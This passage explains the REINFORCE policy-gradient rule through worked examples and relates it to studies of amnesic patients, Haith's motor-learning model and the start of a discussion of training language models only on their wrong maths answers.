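The derivation is easiest for a policy that faces a single situation and chooses among a few actions. Let θ stand for all the policy's parameters, π(a) for the probability of action a under those parameters, and r(a) for the average reward that action a earns. The expected reward J is then

J = Σ π(a) r(a)

where Σ means adding up over all the actions. If there are three equally likely actions, and one always earns 1 while the others earn nothing, J is one third.

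The goal is to change θ so that J goes up. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is a list with one entry for each parameter, which says how fast J rises as that parameter increases. A small step in the direction of ∇J raises the expected reward faster than a step of the same length in any other direction. The average rewards don't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change:

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

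The software can't use this formula directly, because it would need to know r(a) for every action, and it only finds out the reward for the action the policy took. The solution is to multiply and divide each term by π(a):

∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) [∇π(a) / π(a)]

The part in square brackets is the proportional change in the probability, and it equals ∇ ln π(a), the gradient of the probability's natural logarithm. (A rise from 0.10 to 0.11 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 add the same amount to the logarithm, since both are rises of a tenth.) This step is the log-derivative identity, and it gives

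∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ ln π(a)

Each term is now weighted by the probability that the policy picks that action, so the sum is an average over the policy's actions. The software can estimate this average by letting the policy choose an action, observing the reward R, and calculating R × ∇ ln π(a). A single estimate may be far from the true gradient, but the estimates are right on average. The division by π(a) corrects for the policy choosing some actions more often than others. Without it, those actions would gain probability simply from being tried more.

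Subtracting a baseline b and multiplying by a step size α gives the full rule:

change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ ln π(a)

The difference R − b is the advantage. The update makes the sampled action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Williams proved that the average update under this rule points in a direction that increases the expected reward. If every parameter has the same step size, the average update is exactly α∇J. He also stressed that the rule does this without storing anything that could be used to calculate the gradient.

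### A success and a failure

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions, A, B and C, and has one parameter for each, called the action's score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

For a softmax policy, the gradient of the sampled action's log-probability with respect to the action scores has one entry per action. The entry for the sampled action is one minus its probability, and the entry for each other action is the negative of that action's probability.

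All three scores start at zero, so each action has a probability of one third. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The step size and the baseline are both 0.5.

The policy first samples A, which succeeds. The advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and multiplying it by the step size gives 0.25. A's score changes by 0.25 × (1 − 0.333) = +0.167. B's and C's scores each change by 0.25 × (−0.333) = −0.083. The softmax then gives A a probability of about 0.39, and B and C about 0.30 each.

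Next the policy samples B, which fails. The advantage is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and multiplying by the step size gives −0.25. B's score changes by −0.25 × (1 − 0.305) = −0.174. The update for an unsampled action has a minus sign, which cancels the one in −0.25, so A's score rises by 0.25 × 0.391 = 0.098 and C's by 0.25 × 0.305 = 0.076.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
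| Change in score after A succeeds | +0.167 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| New score | 0.167 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| e to the power of the score | 1.181 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| New probability | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Change in score after B fails | +0.098 | −0.174 | +0.076 |
| New score | 0.264 | −0.257 | −0.007 |
| e to the power of the score | 1.303 | 0.773 | 0.993 |
| New probability | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

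C is now more likely than it was before B failed, although the policy has never tried C. The probabilities have to add up to one, so whatever B loses goes to the other actions. If C is worse than B, this update has moved some probability to a worse action, and only later samples of C can correct that.

A's score rose more than C's after B failed, because the unsampled scores move in proportion to their current probabilities and A's was higher. A went from 1.28 to 1.31 times as likely as C, even though B's failure gives no evidence about which of the two is better. By contrast, removing a bead from one of Michie's matchboxes doesn't change the relative odds of the other moves.

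The order of the two episodes also matters, because each update depends on the probabilities at the time. If B's failure comes first, the final probabilities of A and B are 0.417 and 0.258, instead of 0.425 and 0.252. Any of the three actions can succeed or fail, so there are six possible episodes at each step and 36 possible histories of two episodes. All 36 end in different scores, so someone who knew the starting scores, the step size and the baseline could work out from the final scores which history had occurred.

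The policy never had a list of its attempts, but for the first few episodes an outsider could reconstruct one from its parameters. That would not work for long. If the computer stores each score as a 32-bit number, the three scores have at most 2⁹⁶ possible combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸. After 38 episodes there are more possible histories than that, so some of them must end in the same scores.

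### What the baseline changes

Subtracting 0.5 from every reward does not change, on average, what the policy learns. At the start of the example, the policy samples A a third of the time, and the baseline then contributes −0.5 × 0.667 = −0.333 to A's score, leaving out the step size. The other two thirds of the time, it samples B or C, and the contribution is −0.5 × (−0.333) = +0.167. Weighted by how often they occur, these contributions average to zero.

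The same cancellation happens for any policy. The probabilities add up to one, so a change in the parameters that raises some probabilities must lower others by the same total. The average of ∇ ln π(a) over the policy's choices is therefore zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a baseline, as long as the baseline is the same whichever action the policy samples. The baseline may still depend on the situation, the parameters or past rewards.

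The baseline does change individual updates. With a baseline of zero, A's success would have moved the scores twice as far, and B's failure would not have moved them at all, since its reward was zero. That version of the rule strengthens actions that succeed but does not weaken those that fail, like Thorndike's later law. Williams showed that an older scheme of this kind, which engineers call "linear reward-inaction", is a special case of REINFORCE. For a learner like this one, Thorndike's later law produces the same change on average as his earlier one, which included punishment.

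They can still end up in different places. Williams pointed out that linear reward-inaction always settles on one action, sometimes the worse one, even though its average movement is always towards the better. A policy that happens to sample the worse action several times early on strengthens it each time, and so becomes less likely to try the better one. He compared this to a random walk between two barriers, where a walker who drifts to the right may still hit the left-hand barrier first.

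Suppose one action always earns a reward of 1 and another always earns 0.8. With a baseline of zero, each update strengthens whichever of the two the policy samples. With a baseline of 0.9, the first has an advantage of 0.1 and the second has an advantage of −0.1, so the update favours the better action whichever one the policy samples. Any baseline between 0.8 and 1 would have this effect.

Van Roy gives a noisier example, with two actions that succeed 96 and 94 per cent of the time. Without a baseline, almost every choice earns a reward of 1 and becomes more likely, so the probability of the better action swings up and down and doesn't reliably settle. He then uses the running average of past rewards, about 0.95, as the baseline. A success then has an advantage of only 0.05, and the policy reliably comes to choose the better action. A much smaller step size would also have steadied learning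 without a baseline, but would have made it very slow.

### Actions that came before the reward

In a game or a mathematical proof, the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Deciding which earlier actions to change is called credit assignment. The simplest version of REINFORCE for episodes with many steps adds up ∇ ln π for every action in the episode, then multiplies the total by the advantage at the end.

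Suppose the three-action policy, with its starting scores, samples A and then B before it gets a reward. Sampling A adds 0.667 to A's entry in the total and subtracts 0.333 from each of the others. Sampling B adds 0.667 to B's entry and subtracts 0.333 from each of the others. The total is +0.333 for A, +0.333 for B and −0.667 for C. If the episode succeeds, the update raises the scores of A and B equally and lowers C's.

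The software can keep this total as one running sum for each parameter, because none of the terms depends on the eventual reward. As Williams showed, it then doesn't have to store the whole episode until the reward arrives. The running sums serve the same purpose as Thorndike's physiological trace. They are a poor record of the episode, since B followed by A gives the same total as A followed by B.

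Williams wrote that this method is especially slow because it spreads credit or blame "uniformly over all past times". Irrelevant actions appear in both successes and failures, so their updates tend to cancel out. Longer episodes contain more irrelevant actions, so it takes more episodes for the updates to cancel.

When rewards arrive throughout an episode, the software can easily improve the update by crediting each action only with the rewards that followed it, since an action can't affect earlier rewards. If three actions in a row earn 1, 0 and 1, the first gets credit for 2, and the second and third get credit for 1 each. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, as it usually does when a program checks a model's final answer.

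A learned critic can help in that case. It is a second set of adjustable numbers, often a separate neural network, that estimates how much reward to expect from a given point in the episode. Suppose it estimates a 40 per cent chance of success halfway through a solution and 70 per cent after the next step. The increase suggests that the step was a good one, whatever happens later. The critic can learn in a similar way, by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next step. Van Roy describes this method, called temporal-difference learning, as a way to avoid simulating many complete episodes to estimate what one action is worth.

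The critic retains something of past outcomes, in the form of an average expectation. The simplest critic, for a single situation, is a running average. After the nth reward, it moves its estimate 1/n of the way towards that reward. If the rewards have been 1, 0, 1 and 1, it holds the estimate 0.75 and the count 4, and would hold the same two numbers if the 0 had come first. Many critics instead move by a fixed fraction each time, so older rewards count for less. With a fraction of a tenth, a reward from twenty episodes ago has a weight of only about 1 per cent in the estimate.

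A critic is also usually part of the training software, and the finished policy can run without it. GRPO has no critic and uses the other answers to the same question as its baseline.

### One update, many situations

So far each action has had its own score, much as each matchbox has its own beads. A neural network instead calculates its scores from features of the situation, using the same parameters every time. Even a policy with just two parameters shows the effect of sharing them.

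Suppose a machine can either press a lever or not. It detects two features, a light and a buzzer, and records each as 1 if on and 0 if off. In the first situation both are on, (1, 1), and in the second only the light is on, (1, 0). The machine has one weight for each feature, and its score for pressing is the sum of the weights of the features that are on. The probability of pressing is 1 / (1 + e^−score), which is the softmax for two actions when the score for not pressing stays at zero.

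For a policy like this, the REINFORCE update for each weight is

change in weight = α × (R − b) × (y − p) × x

where y is 1 if the machine pressed and 0 if it didn't, p was its probability of pressing, and x is the value of the feature. A weight whose feature was off doesn't change.

Both weights start at zero, so the probability of pressing is one half in either situation. The machine faces the first situation, presses the lever and succeeds. With the same step size and baseline as before, each weight rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.125. The score in the first situation rises from 0 to 0.25, and the probability of pressing rises to 56 per cent. The score in the second situation, with the light alone, also rises from 0 to 0.125, which raises the probability of pressing there to 53 per cent, though the machine has never been in that situation.

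An update made in one situation changes the score in another in proportion to the inner product of their features, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The inner product of (1, 1) with itself is 2, and with (1, 0) it is 1, so an update made at (1, 1) changes the score at (1, 0) by half as much as its own. But the inner product of (1, 0) with itself is also 1, so a success with the light alone would raise the scores in both situations equally.

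This doesn't fit Thorndike's picture of a separate bond for each situation, because the lever-pressing machine has no number that belongs to the second situation alone. Its tendency to press there depends on weights shared with other situations, so it can change without the machine ever seeing the light alone. That is useful if the two situations call for the same response. If pressing fails with the light alone, the machine can still learn the difference. For example, weights of −1 for the light and 2 for the buzzer give a score of −1 for the light alone and 1 for both together. But the machine needs attempts with the light alone to learn this, and until then its success in the first situation makes it more likely to get the second one wrong.

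Sharing also means that different histories can produce the same parameters. Suppose that, starting again from zero, the machine succeeds once with the light alone and once with the buzzer alone. The first success raises the light's weight to 0.125, and the second raises the buzzer's weight to 0.125. These are the same weights that the single success with the light and buzzer together produced, so an investigator could not tell from the parameters which history had occurred.

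*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyses the same kind of spread in language models. Like the lever-pressing machine, the last layer of a language model multiplies features by weights to get scores, one for every token, but earlier layers calculate the features. Tomihari measured how similar these features were for different pieces of text, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.61 in one model with about 3 billion parameters and 0.66 in another. The two situations in the lever example score 0.71 on the same scale.

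With features this similar, an update on one text carries over to many others. Tomihari split an update's effect into a part that depends on how similar the features are and a part that depends on how the features themselves change. If no two texts have features that point in opposing directions, the first part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever text comes before it. If "therefore" is rewarded in one proof, this part would also raise it in other proofs and, to some extent, in recipes. Tomihari suggests that this helps explain why reinforcement learning makes language models more confident and their answers less varied. The second part can distinguish between contexts much better, so the overall effect of an update can be more specific to the context.

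### Where ordinary updates go

On average, REINFORCE follows the gradient of expected reward, the direction that increases expected reward fastest over a small step. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) argues that this is often a poor direction for learning over many steps, for two reasons.

Ordinary policy gradients give too little weight to tasks that the policy usually fails. Consider a question with two possible answers. If the policy gives the correct one with probability p, the average push on that answer's score is p(1 − p). A question that the policy gets right 1 per cent of the time gets the same push, 0.0099, as one that it gets right 99 per cent of the time. The hard question has far more room for improvement, but the policy rarely samples the correct answer, so it rarely has a success to strengthen. Supervised training shows the correct answer every time and gives a push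 of 1 − p, which is 99 times as large for the hard question as for the easy one.

Osband goes further and says that more of an image classifier's update comes from an image it gets right 99 per cent of the time than from one it gets right half the time. That is true of the weight p that the method gives to each image. But the log-probability of an answer that is already nearly certain barely changes with its score. With this included, the image it gets right half the time produces the larger update, 0.25 against 0.0099. The comparison with supervised training still supports his main point.

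The other problem is noise from rare failures. Suppose a policy chooses A with probability 0.98, and B and C with probability 0.01 each. With the earlier step size and baseline, a success with A raises A's score by only 0.005. If the policy samples B and fails, B's score falls by nearly 0.25, about 50 times as much. The policy already avoids B, so it gains very little from this large update, which can also move shared parameters in an unhelpful direction.

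To fix this, Osband multiplies each update by a number between 0 and 1, which he calls a gate. He computes it from what he calls "delight", the advantage multiplied by the action's surprisal. Surprisal is −ln π(a), which is large when the action was unlikely. The gate is near 1 when a very unlikely action succeeds, near 0 when a very unlikely action fails, and about one half when the action was likely. In the example, the gate for B's failure is 1/11. If B had succeeded, the gate would have been 10/11, so B's success would count ten times as much as its failure.

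The gate also shifts some weight towards hard questions. The table shows the average push on the correct answer's score with two possible answers, a reward of 1 or 0 and a baseline of zero.

| Chance of a correct answer | Ordinary policy gradient | Gated policy gradient | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0050 | 0.01 |

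The gate roughly halves the push on the easy question and leaves the push on the hard one almost unchanged. The hard question now gets twice the push of the easy one, still far from the ratio in supervised training. A gate can only adjust updates from answers the policy has sampled, so it can't supply correct answers the policy never samples.

Osband tested the method on a standard set of handwritten digits, telling the network only whether each guess was right. The gated version closed about half of the gap between ordinary policy gradients and training on the correct labels. It kept its lead when the network made 100 guesses per image, which removes most of the sampling noise, so noise reduction can't fully explain the improvement. When a small language-model-style network had to repeat a sequence backwards, the gated version beat REINFORCE, PPO and another method, and its advantage grew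 with the length of the sequence. It also matched or beat the best alternative on most of 28 simulated control tasks, although with only three runs of each. Osband lists large-scale training of language models among the open questions.

With this improvement, the guarantee that Williams proved no longer holds. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) describes the gated rule as deliberately biased, meaning its average update is no longer the gradient of expected reward. A separate proof is therefore needed to show that the rule still reaches the best policy.

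*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) provides one for policies that have separate parameters for each situation. It also shows how badly the ordinary gradient can do even without sampling noise. In its example, three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing them with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The second-best action's score initially rises more than four times as fast as the best action's, because the policy chooses it five times as often. The policy therefore drifts towards the second-best action, and the more often it chooses that action, the more slowly the best action's score can rise. The ordinary gradient took more than 7,000 updates to escape, while the gated version escaped much faster.

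The proof does not extend to shared parameters. Mei and Osband construct a case in which two situations need opposite changes to the same parameters, and the gated rule settles permanently on a compromise that is worse than the best available policy. The gated rule still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary one in their experiments with handwritten digits, where a small network shares its parameters across all the images.

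## People who learn from feedback without recalling practice

REINFORCE improves a policy without storing the attempts it learns from. Testing whether people can learn this way is hard because healthy people remember their practice. Someone who picks the right object on the tenth attempt may recall what happened on the ninth. People with profound amnesia lose such memories within minutes, so anything they still know how to do a week later must depend on something else.

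In 2005 Bayley, Frascino and Squire published a study of two men with profound amnesia, known as EP and GP. Both had large lesions in the medial temporal lobes, a region on the inner side of the brain that includes the hippocampus. Neither could form new declarative memories, the conscious memories of facts and events.

### Eight pairs of objects

The experimenters showed the men two objects at a time and asked them to choose one. There were eight pairs, and the same object in each pair was always correct. Healthy adults can learn this kind of task in a day, but the men improved slowly. EP's score rose from 45 to 85 per cent over 36 sessions, and GP's from 55 to 92.5 per cent over 28.

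At the start of each session, neither man could describe the task, the instructions or the objects. Within a session they could probably remember the last few outcomes briefly, which may have helped their scores. But this would have helped them equally in the first and last sessions, so it doesn't explain why they improved over the weeks.

Two further tests examined what the men had learned. In the sorting test, the experimenters presented all sixteen objects and asked each man to separate the correct ones from the rest. EP scored 56.3 per cent, or nine out of sixteen, and GP scored 50 per cent. Someone sorting by coin toss would do at least as well as EP about 40 per cent of the time. Neither man could reliably sort the objects, although both could choose the correct one from a pair.

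In the re-pairing test, the experimenters put each correct object with an incorrect object from a different pair. The men still mostly chose correctly. If they had learned a separate response to each pair, as MENACE has a separate matchbox for each position, every new combination would have been unfamiliar and they would have had to guess. Their preferences must have been attached to the individual objects. In that respect they were more like the lever-pressing machine, whose weight for the light affects its behaviour whether or not the buzzer is on. The test can't show whether the men had learned to approach the correct objects or to avoid the incorrect ones, because each new pair contained one of each.

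So the men's knowledge carried over to new pairs, but not to a new kind of question. They had learned to choose certain objects, but the sorting test gives no sign that they had learned that those objects were correct. Bayley and colleagues called this habit learning, meaning the slow build-up of an association between an object and a response. They did not mean habit in the stricter sense used in the devaluation experiments, which neither test measures.

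### Patients who did not learn

Six years earlier, Hood, Postle and Corkin (1999), in *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task*, reported almost the opposite result. One of their two patients was HM, probably the most famous patient in memory research, who lost much of both medial temporal lobes in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. The other was PN, a woman with similarly severe amnesia after encephalitis.

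The task used ten pairs of everyday objects, such as a sponge and a toy boat, with a dime hidden under one object in each pair. HM first chose an object from each pair, and the experimenters then made the other object the correct one, so that he couldn't succeed by following his existing preferences. He pointed at his choice in the first experiment, but in the later ones he and PN had to reach out and move the object, because a habit might depend on making a definite movement.

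| Patient and response | Trials | Correct on first day | Correct on last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM, pointing | 360 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| HM, reaching | 360 | 41.7% | 61.7% |
| HM, reaching, six months later | 420 | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| PN, reaching | 360 | 36.7% | 46.7% |

Only HM's improvement in the second experiment was statistically significant, and it did not recur in the third. Healthy people of about HM's age improved from 47 to 90 per cent within one day of the pointing version, and they made it clear that they were memorising the answers.

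HM also showed the reverse of EP's and GP's pattern. He had some sense of which objects he had seen before, but had not learned which of them hid the money. After the third experiment, the researchers repeatedly showed him each object beside a similar one he had not seen in the task, such as a red toothbrush beside a green one. He picked out the familiar object 65 per cent of the time at first, and 90 per cent in the last two rounds.

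Hood and colleagues considered several explanations for why HM and PN failed to learn the task. Humans might be unable to learn it by habit. HM's conscious strategies might have interfered, since he often chose whichever object he thought more useful, even after the experimenters encouraged him to follow his gut feeling. But PN had no consistent strategy and also failed. The patients' brain damage might have differed from that of the monkeys that succeed on similar tasks.

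HM and PN might also have stopped too soon. In three studies of monkeys that saw the same pairs several times a day, healthy animals needed an average of 330 to 530 trials to master the task, and animals with medial temporal lesions needed 902 to 1,426. HM and PN had no more than 420 trials in any one experiment, while EP and GP had far more. GP's final score of 92.5 per cent requires at least 40 trials, so if it came from one session and his sessions were all the same length, he had at least 1,120 trials in total. That minimum is within the range for the monkeys with lesions.

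The number of trials is therefore a plausible but unproven reason for the different results. Hood and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which amnesic patients worked on a similar task for 20 days without significant learning. That is fewer than GP's 28 sessions, but if EP and GP improved at all steadily, their progress should have been visible by their twentieth session.

Results from other tasks are also mixed. *Emotion-based learning*, a review of research with the Iowa Gambling Task, describes a patient called SL who became profoundly amnesic after a stroke. In this task, players choose cards from several decks and try to learn which decks pay best in the long run. SL did about as well as healthy players in each of three weekly sessions, although he could not recall the earlier sessions or recognise the examiner. The review notes that not every amnesic patient learns the task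 and that SL may be a rare case.

### One memory system or two

The usual interpretation of patients like EP and GP is that people have at least two memory systems. One stores facts and events and depends on the medial temporal lobes. Another slowly builds habits and skills, probably using the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. It can keep working when the first is damaged.

Some psychologists think that a single system could explain the same results if amnesia changes how fast that system learns. The learning rate is the fraction of the distance towards the latest outcome that a person's expectation moves after each trial. A learner with a rate of 0.5 gets halfway in one trial, while a learner with a rate of 0.01 needs 69 trials to get that far. Someone with a very low rate would seem to have lost one kind of memory and kept another, because they would retain almost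 nothing of a single event, such as a conversation, but could still learn a skill through hundreds of repetitions.

Kinder and Shanks (2001), in *Amnesia and the declarative/nondeclarative distinction*, built a neural network on this principle and simulated amnesia by reducing its learning rate. Berry, Kessels and colleagues (2014), in *A Single-System Model Predicts Recognition Memory and Repetition Priming in Amnesia*, tested how well people with amnesia recognised pictures they had seen and how easily they identified those pictures from fragments. A different single-system model predicted the pattern of results for both abilities, which many researchers attribute to separate systems.

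There is also evidence that amnesic patients sometimes know more about a task than researchers have assumed. *Learning strategies in amnesia* (2008) reports a study in which people learned to predict a category from partly reliable clues. The amnesic group learned in the same way as the control group, as the two-system view predicts. But contrary to that view, they also had good explicit knowledge of how the task worked.

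The learning-rate explanation does not fit every patient, however. In *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning*, Dienes, Baddeley and Jansari (2012) tested JC, a man with severe amnesia and damage in the area of the hippocampus. He predicted whether a square would appear on the left or the right, 300 times a day on 18 days. The positions were random, so there was nothing to learn, but people's guesses still tend to follow the recent run of positions. With a high learning rate, the last one or two trials affect guesses a lot and earlier ones very little.

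JC's guesses had a correlation of 0.25 with the square's position on the last two trials, compared with 0.09 for healthy people. Earlier trials influenced him less than they influenced the others. His estimated learning rate was also higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.63. Dienes and colleagues suggest that healthy people adjust their learning rate to suit the task and that people with amnesia may be less able to. They don't conclude that amnesia always raises the rate.

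EP's and GP's sorting scores are also hard to reconcile with the single-system view. A low learning rate would explain why they needed so many sessions, but they were choosing well by the end, and a single system should have let them use the same knowledge in the sorting test. Sorting is a little harder than choosing between two objects. Suppose each object's strength in memory fluctuates at random, and a person picks the stronger of the two. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, someone who chooses correctly 92.5 per cent of the time, as GP did, should sort about 85 per cent of the objects correctly, but GP sorted only 50 per cent correctly. EP should have sorted about 77 per cent correctly, but he managed 56.

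This calculation assumes that the men understood the sorting instructions and kept them in mind, and sixteen objects is a small sample. Even so, the gap is easier to explain if the men could use what they had learned to make a choice but not to answer a question about it.

That doesn't mean memory divides neatly into a conscious system and an unconscious one. Reber (2013) points out that researchers have defined the unconscious kind by what it lacks, either awareness or dependence on the medial temporal lobes, and that nobody can prove either is completely absent. Such a definition also doesn't explain how the learning works. EP and GP learned from feedback without recollecting it, but that doesn't tell us what rule their learning followed.

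### A policy-gradient model of practice

Haith (2026), in *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning*, proposes such a rule for physical skills. Most mathematical theories of motor learning describe how people adjust a movement they already know, for example when their vision is distorted. These theories assume that the learner knows how to correct an error, such as missing to the left. Haith focuses on new skills, which take hundreds or thousands of attempts to master and in which people may not know how to correct their errors.

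He used REINFORCE, with a running average of recent rewards as the baseline. The policy is a bell curve over possible movements. Its mean is the learner's typical movement, and its spread is how much the movements vary. Suppose a player usually releases a ball at 30 degrees but this time releases it at 33. The rule moves the mean slightly towards 33 if the ball lands closer to the target than usual, and away from 33 if it lands farther from the target than usual.

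The rule adjusts the spread similarly. The spread shrinks when a movement close to the mean does better than usual, and grows when a movement far from the mean does better than usual. Both changes reverse when the results are worse than usual.

Haith compared this model with data from earlier experiments on three tasks. In the first, people played virtual skittles, swinging a ball on a string around a post to hit a skittle. Each throw depended on the ball's speed and angle at release. The model needed two numbers for the mean speed and angle and three for their spread, including one for how they varied together. Its reward depended on how close the ball came to the skittle. The model carried over only those five numbers and the running average from one throw to the next, even after thousands of throws.

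People practised for hundreds to thousands of throws, and one player whose results Haith shows made about 2,000. For each block of 60 throws, researchers had measured how much a player could gain by shifting all the throws together, making them less variable, or coordinating speed and angle better. The nine players first shifted their typical throw, then gradually improved on the other two measures. The model improved in the same order but took somewhat longer to find a good typical throw.

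In the second task, thirteen people moved a cursor with both hands. Moving the left hand forwards and backwards sent the cursor left and right, while moving the right hand left and right sent it forwards and backwards. The model started from random movements and learned the task in about 2,500 trials, roughly as many as people needed, but it took about 1,000 trials to reach the level at which people began.

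Haith then set the model's initial policy to match each person's behaviour in 120 early trials. From there, the model's improvement closely followed the human curve. Both people and the model improved mostly by becoming less variable.

The third task was to steer a cursor through a narrow arc-shaped channel by moving the wrist. People improved over about 1,000 trials, mainly because their paths became more consistent. Haith modelled each movement as a choice of six points to aim for in turn, and the model adjusted the position and spread of those points. Its success rate rose at about the same pace as people's over 960 trials. He suggests that the greater consistency may come from better choices of where to aim. Researchers had taken it as a sign that people were getting better at carrying out a movement they had already chosen.

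### What the matching curves can show

The match in pace is weak evidence, because Haith set the learning rate separately for each task so that the model would learn about as fast as people did. In the cursor task he also gave the spread its own, slower rate, because with a shared rate the model's variability fell faster than people's. The skittles result is more informative because a single learning rate governed all five numbers, so he couldn't directly tune the order in which the model improved its aim and its consistency.

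The journal eLife published the paper with an assessment and two anonymous reviews. The assessment describes the evidence as convincing, but concludes that the work falls short of a "general theory of motor learning" because the paper doesn't clearly describe when its framework gives unique insights or predictions.

The first reviewer of *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning* found it unsurprising that the model fit the data. People in all three tasks became more accurate and less variable, as will a model that adjusts a mean and a spread to earn more reward. The reviewer also pointed out that people could see where they had missed in every task, so they could have used the direction of each miss to correct themselves. A policy-gradient learner can't do this, but both kinds of learner could produce similar learning curves.

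The second reviewer asked how the model would generalise, a major feature of human learning. Haith's cursor model shares parameters between neighbouring targets, so practice with one target affects movements to those nearby, but he doesn't test whether people's learning spreads in the same way. The reviewer also questioned whether a brain could carry out the rule in its simplest form, because the rule compares the actual movement with the one the policy would have produced without random variation.

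Haith acknowledges that people clearly differ from the model in two ways, one of which is that they start far better than a random policy. He attributes this to reasoning, because a person who understands a task can rule out most of the useless movements before trying them. He suggests that reasoning matters mainly at the start, though it may help later by setting the standard for a good result. For example, a novice golfer and an expert would judge the same swing differently.

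The other difference is that people often vary their movements more after an error, apparently to look for something better. Haith writes that the basic rule doesn't predict this. The second reviewer disagreed, because the rule can increase variation when a movement close to the mean does worse than usual.

The reviewer is right about single updates, but this may not be enough to produce the human pattern. Once the mean is close to the best movement, most bad results come from movements far from the mean, and the rule reduces the spread after those. At that stage, a learner following the rule would usually become less variable after an error rather than more. Haith suggests that people's extra variation may occur only in experiments where they learn just whether they succeeded or failed. People can then infer little from a single result about which way to adjust, so trying a wider range of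 movements is more useful.

A model can also reproduce learning curves by a mechanism that people don't use. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) summarises an example from the psychologist Anne Collins, who studies how people learn which responses earn rewards. She argues that people often combine a fast working memory, which holds a few recent outcomes, with a slow habit process that doesn't depend on outcomes.

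Suppose someone remembers that the left button worked last time and presses it again. A slow habit process strengthens whatever the person does, whether or not it succeeds. Working memory keeps leading the person to the correct button, so pressing it becomes habitual. The habit process never uses the reward, although to an observer reward seems to be gradually strengthening the response. In seven datasets from hundreds of people, this combination of working memory and habit explained the choices better than reinforcement learning did.

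EP and GP are harder to explain in this way, because they couldn't remember outcomes from one session to the next. They may still have remembered outcomes long enough within a session to choose the correct objects more often, and a habit process could have built on that.

Healthy people probably use more memory than any of these simple rules allow. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) fitted flexible neural-network models to a large set of human choices and found that the successful models needed several independent memory variables that could track the past in detail. A single running estimate of reward for each option was not enough. The data concern choices between options, not physical practice, so they don't directly contradict Haith's model.

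In *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, Tsay, Kim, Haith and colleagues make a similar case for conscious strategy in physical skills. The belief that motor learning is unconscious comes largely from HM, who got better at drawing in a mirror over several sessions without remembering any of them. Tsay and colleagues point out that he may still have worked out strategies within each session. When healthy people learn to reach for targets with mirror-reversed feedback and say where they intend to aim, deliberate changes of aim can account for more than 90 per cent of their learning.

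Experiments that hide the size and direction of each miss would be a better test of whether people follow a policy-gradient rule, because a learner can't correct the error directly. Some already exist. In one, people heard a pleasant sound if their reach passed through an invisible zone and a buzz if it didn't, while the zone slowly moved. They learned to follow it, and Haith notes that researchers have explained behaviour in some simple tasks of this type with rules closely related to the policy-gradient rule. But these are also the tasks in which people vary their movements more after errors. When the experimenters told people to stop using any strategy and reach straight for the visible target, only a small part of the learning remained.

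## A language model trained only on its mistakes

Training software can choose which episodes go into an update, so it can train a model only on its failures. An experimenter can't do this with people practising a skill, because their successes affect them too. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained language models on maths problems and left every correct answer out of the updates. The updates only made wrong answers less likely, yet the models got much better at giving right ones. Thorndike's later law, in which only reward has any effect, would not have predicted this.

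### One mark for the whole answer

A language model is a policy that chooses the next token, and an answer is a series of these choices. If the model gives the first token of a three-token answer a probability of 0.5, the second 0.8 and the third 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. To make an answer more or less likely, training has to change the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

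Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as 17 times 24. The program marks the final answer but not the working, for example with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) turns these marks into advantages. The model writes several answers to the same question. The software subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark, then divides by the standard deviation. If two out of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If six are right, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. Each answer with the rarer result therefore counts for more.

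Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a solution starts with a correct addition and then goes wrong, the update makes both the addition and the error less likely.

The software often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and after the first update the policy differs from the one that wrote them. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's update by a ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. It also uses a safeguard from PPO called clipping, which ignores a token once this ratio has moved more than a set amount, typically 20 per cent, in the direction of the update. On the first update the ratio is 1, and the rule is REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline and an extra scaling factor.

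### Training on half of the marks

Zhu and colleagues trained two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has about 7 billion parameters and specialises in maths. Qwen3-4B is a smaller general model. It has a "thinking" mode for reasoning at length before answering, but the researchers turned this off for both training and testing.

The models trained on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each batch, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems. One run of each model used only the correct answers and another used only the wrong ones, which the paper calls positive and negative sample reinforcement. Other runs used both, with GRPO or PPO.

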